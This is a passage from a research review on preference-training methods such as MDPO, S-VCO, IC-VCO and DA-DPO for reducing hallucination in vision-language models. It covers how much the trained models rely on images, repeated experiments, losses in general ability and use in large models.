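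*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that poor data may have hidden the benefit of the correct regions. Only 30% of the training questions in its experiments, and about the same share of test questions, came with all the visual information needed for an answer. The object detector often missed or misidentified the relevant object, and matching objects by position marked many irrelevant ones as relevant. So although the 2020 results show that the reported gains were not evidence of grounding, they don't rule out that such training can improve it.

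For image pairs, the equivalent control would use rejected images that differ only in details the answer doesn't mention. If the answer describes the colour of a bus, the edit could change a tree behind it. MDPO's test with unrelated images is fairly close to this control, but not the same, because the answer is false for most unrelated images. Its result is better than the 2020 pattern, since the choice of image clearly mattered on Object HalBench, though much less on MMHal-Bench.

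### Removing images from trained models

None of the experiments discussed here measures how accurate models trained with MDPO, Image-DPO, S-VCO or IC-VCO remain when the test images are removed. Wu and colleagues removed images only for the untrained model, to rank benchmarks by how much they depend on vision. S-VCO brought the largest gains on the three most dependent benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench. On ScienceQA, where images improve the untrained model's score by only about 4%, S-VCO slightly lowered Interleave's accuracy. This pattern is consistent with the trained models using the image more. But those three benchmarks also ask for free-form answers that a language model grades, so a change in writing style could contribute to the gains.

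Some partial tests change the image. The V-DPO paper measured how strongly the trained model preferred the matching image, using probabilities rather than accuracy. In the test with masked objects, MDPO made LLaVA-1.5-7B less likely to mention the missing object. That study did not check whether the same model still mentioned the object when it was visible, so the drop could again be partly due to caution.

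None of the studies tests a preference-trained model on new pairs of ordinary photographs that differ in a single fact, with DPO as a baseline. The best substitutes are ViLP, NaturalBench and HallusionBench, because they are designed to compare answers across images. However, the images in a ViLP or NaturalBench comparison can differ in more than the key detail.

### Repeated experiments

Other groups have rerun MDPO and S-VCO, but only as baselines for their own methods. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with MDPO on the original kind of preference data, the model scored 2.39 on MMHal-Bench, the same as in Wang and colleagues' paper. Its hallucination rate was 57%, compared with 54% in that paper, and was no better than before training. In the same run, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 53.2% on CVBench and from 56.0% to 50.3% on MMVP, but rose from 35.3% to 44.2% on RealWorldQA. Because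 these changes are large and go in opposite directions, it is risky to judge the method from one or two benchmarks.

S-VCO's results also depend on who ran the comparison. On the Interleave model, it scored well above MDPO in Wu and colleagues' tests but below it in Deng and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different training data and benchmarks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. S-VCO beat ordinary DPO in both sets of tests, which is some confirmation of its value. None of the studies discussed here is a replication by a group without a competing method.

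Shin (2026), in *BTS*, reports a negative result for a related method that uses response pairs. Shin had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer questions without their images, then used those answers as the rejected examples for DPO and reference answers as the preferred ones. Training lowered accuracy on two of POPE's three sets of questions and did not significantly change the rate of invented objects in captions. Giving extra weight to the words most typical of image-free answers had no measurable effect, but this was a weak test because the average weight rose by only 3%. The M3ID group had raised POPE accuracy with similar training, but took its preferred answers from contrastive decoding. The different results could be due to that or to the data.

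### Costs to general ability

Preference training can also reduce abilities unrelated to hallucination. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models after ordinary DPO on response pairs. Their method of the same name gives less influence to pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart, because they believe models overfit to them. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on the 180,000 pairs from Bootstrapped Preference Optimization.

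| Test | Before training | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (compositional questions) | 62.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| SEED-Bench (multiple choice) | 66.1% | 57.8% | 64.8% |
| MME perception score | 1,511 | 1,409 | 1,407 |
| LLaVA-Bench (free-form answers) | 63.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 |

The large fall on GQA may partly reflect a change in answer format, since the same model improved on free-form questions. The amount of data or its source also seems to matter. After DPO on 10,000 pairs from another collection, GQA accuracy was 59.8% and SEED-Bench accuracy was 63.5%. On OneVision, DPO lowered GQA accuracy from 59.6% to 55.0% and the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.0 to 72.9. It also reduced AMBER coverage from 74.8% to 66.5%, and DA-DPO reduced it further, to 64.1%. Ordinary DPO can therefore make descriptions less complete even when the training uses no image pairs.

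These figures are only weak evidence about image pairs themselves, because Qiu and colleagues report no general-ability scores for MDPO. In studies that test image-pair methods more broadly, any losses are usually small. Image-DPO slightly raised the MM-Vet scores of all three models tested. IC-VCO with edited images raised the BLINK score by more than four points on both models. The clearest losses occurred with MDPO on LLaVA-1.5, which lowered reading accuracy and the CVBench and MMVP scores.

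### Use in large models

The image-pair results in this section come from models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, most released in 2023 or 2024. None of the studies discussed here reports training a large current model on image pairs. Developers rarely publish their full training recipes, so this is only weak evidence that they don't use the method. OpenAI describes training GPT-5 on requests with missing images, but the training it describes does not compare one answer across two images.

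The benefit may be smaller in stronger models. IC-VCO's lead over DPO was much smaller on OneVision than on Interleave, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The commercial models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested already usually answer according to the picture, even when it is surprising, so there is less to correct. An experiment on a large model would need a strong DPO baseline trained on both images of each pair, because such a baseline achieved most of the improvement on OneVision.
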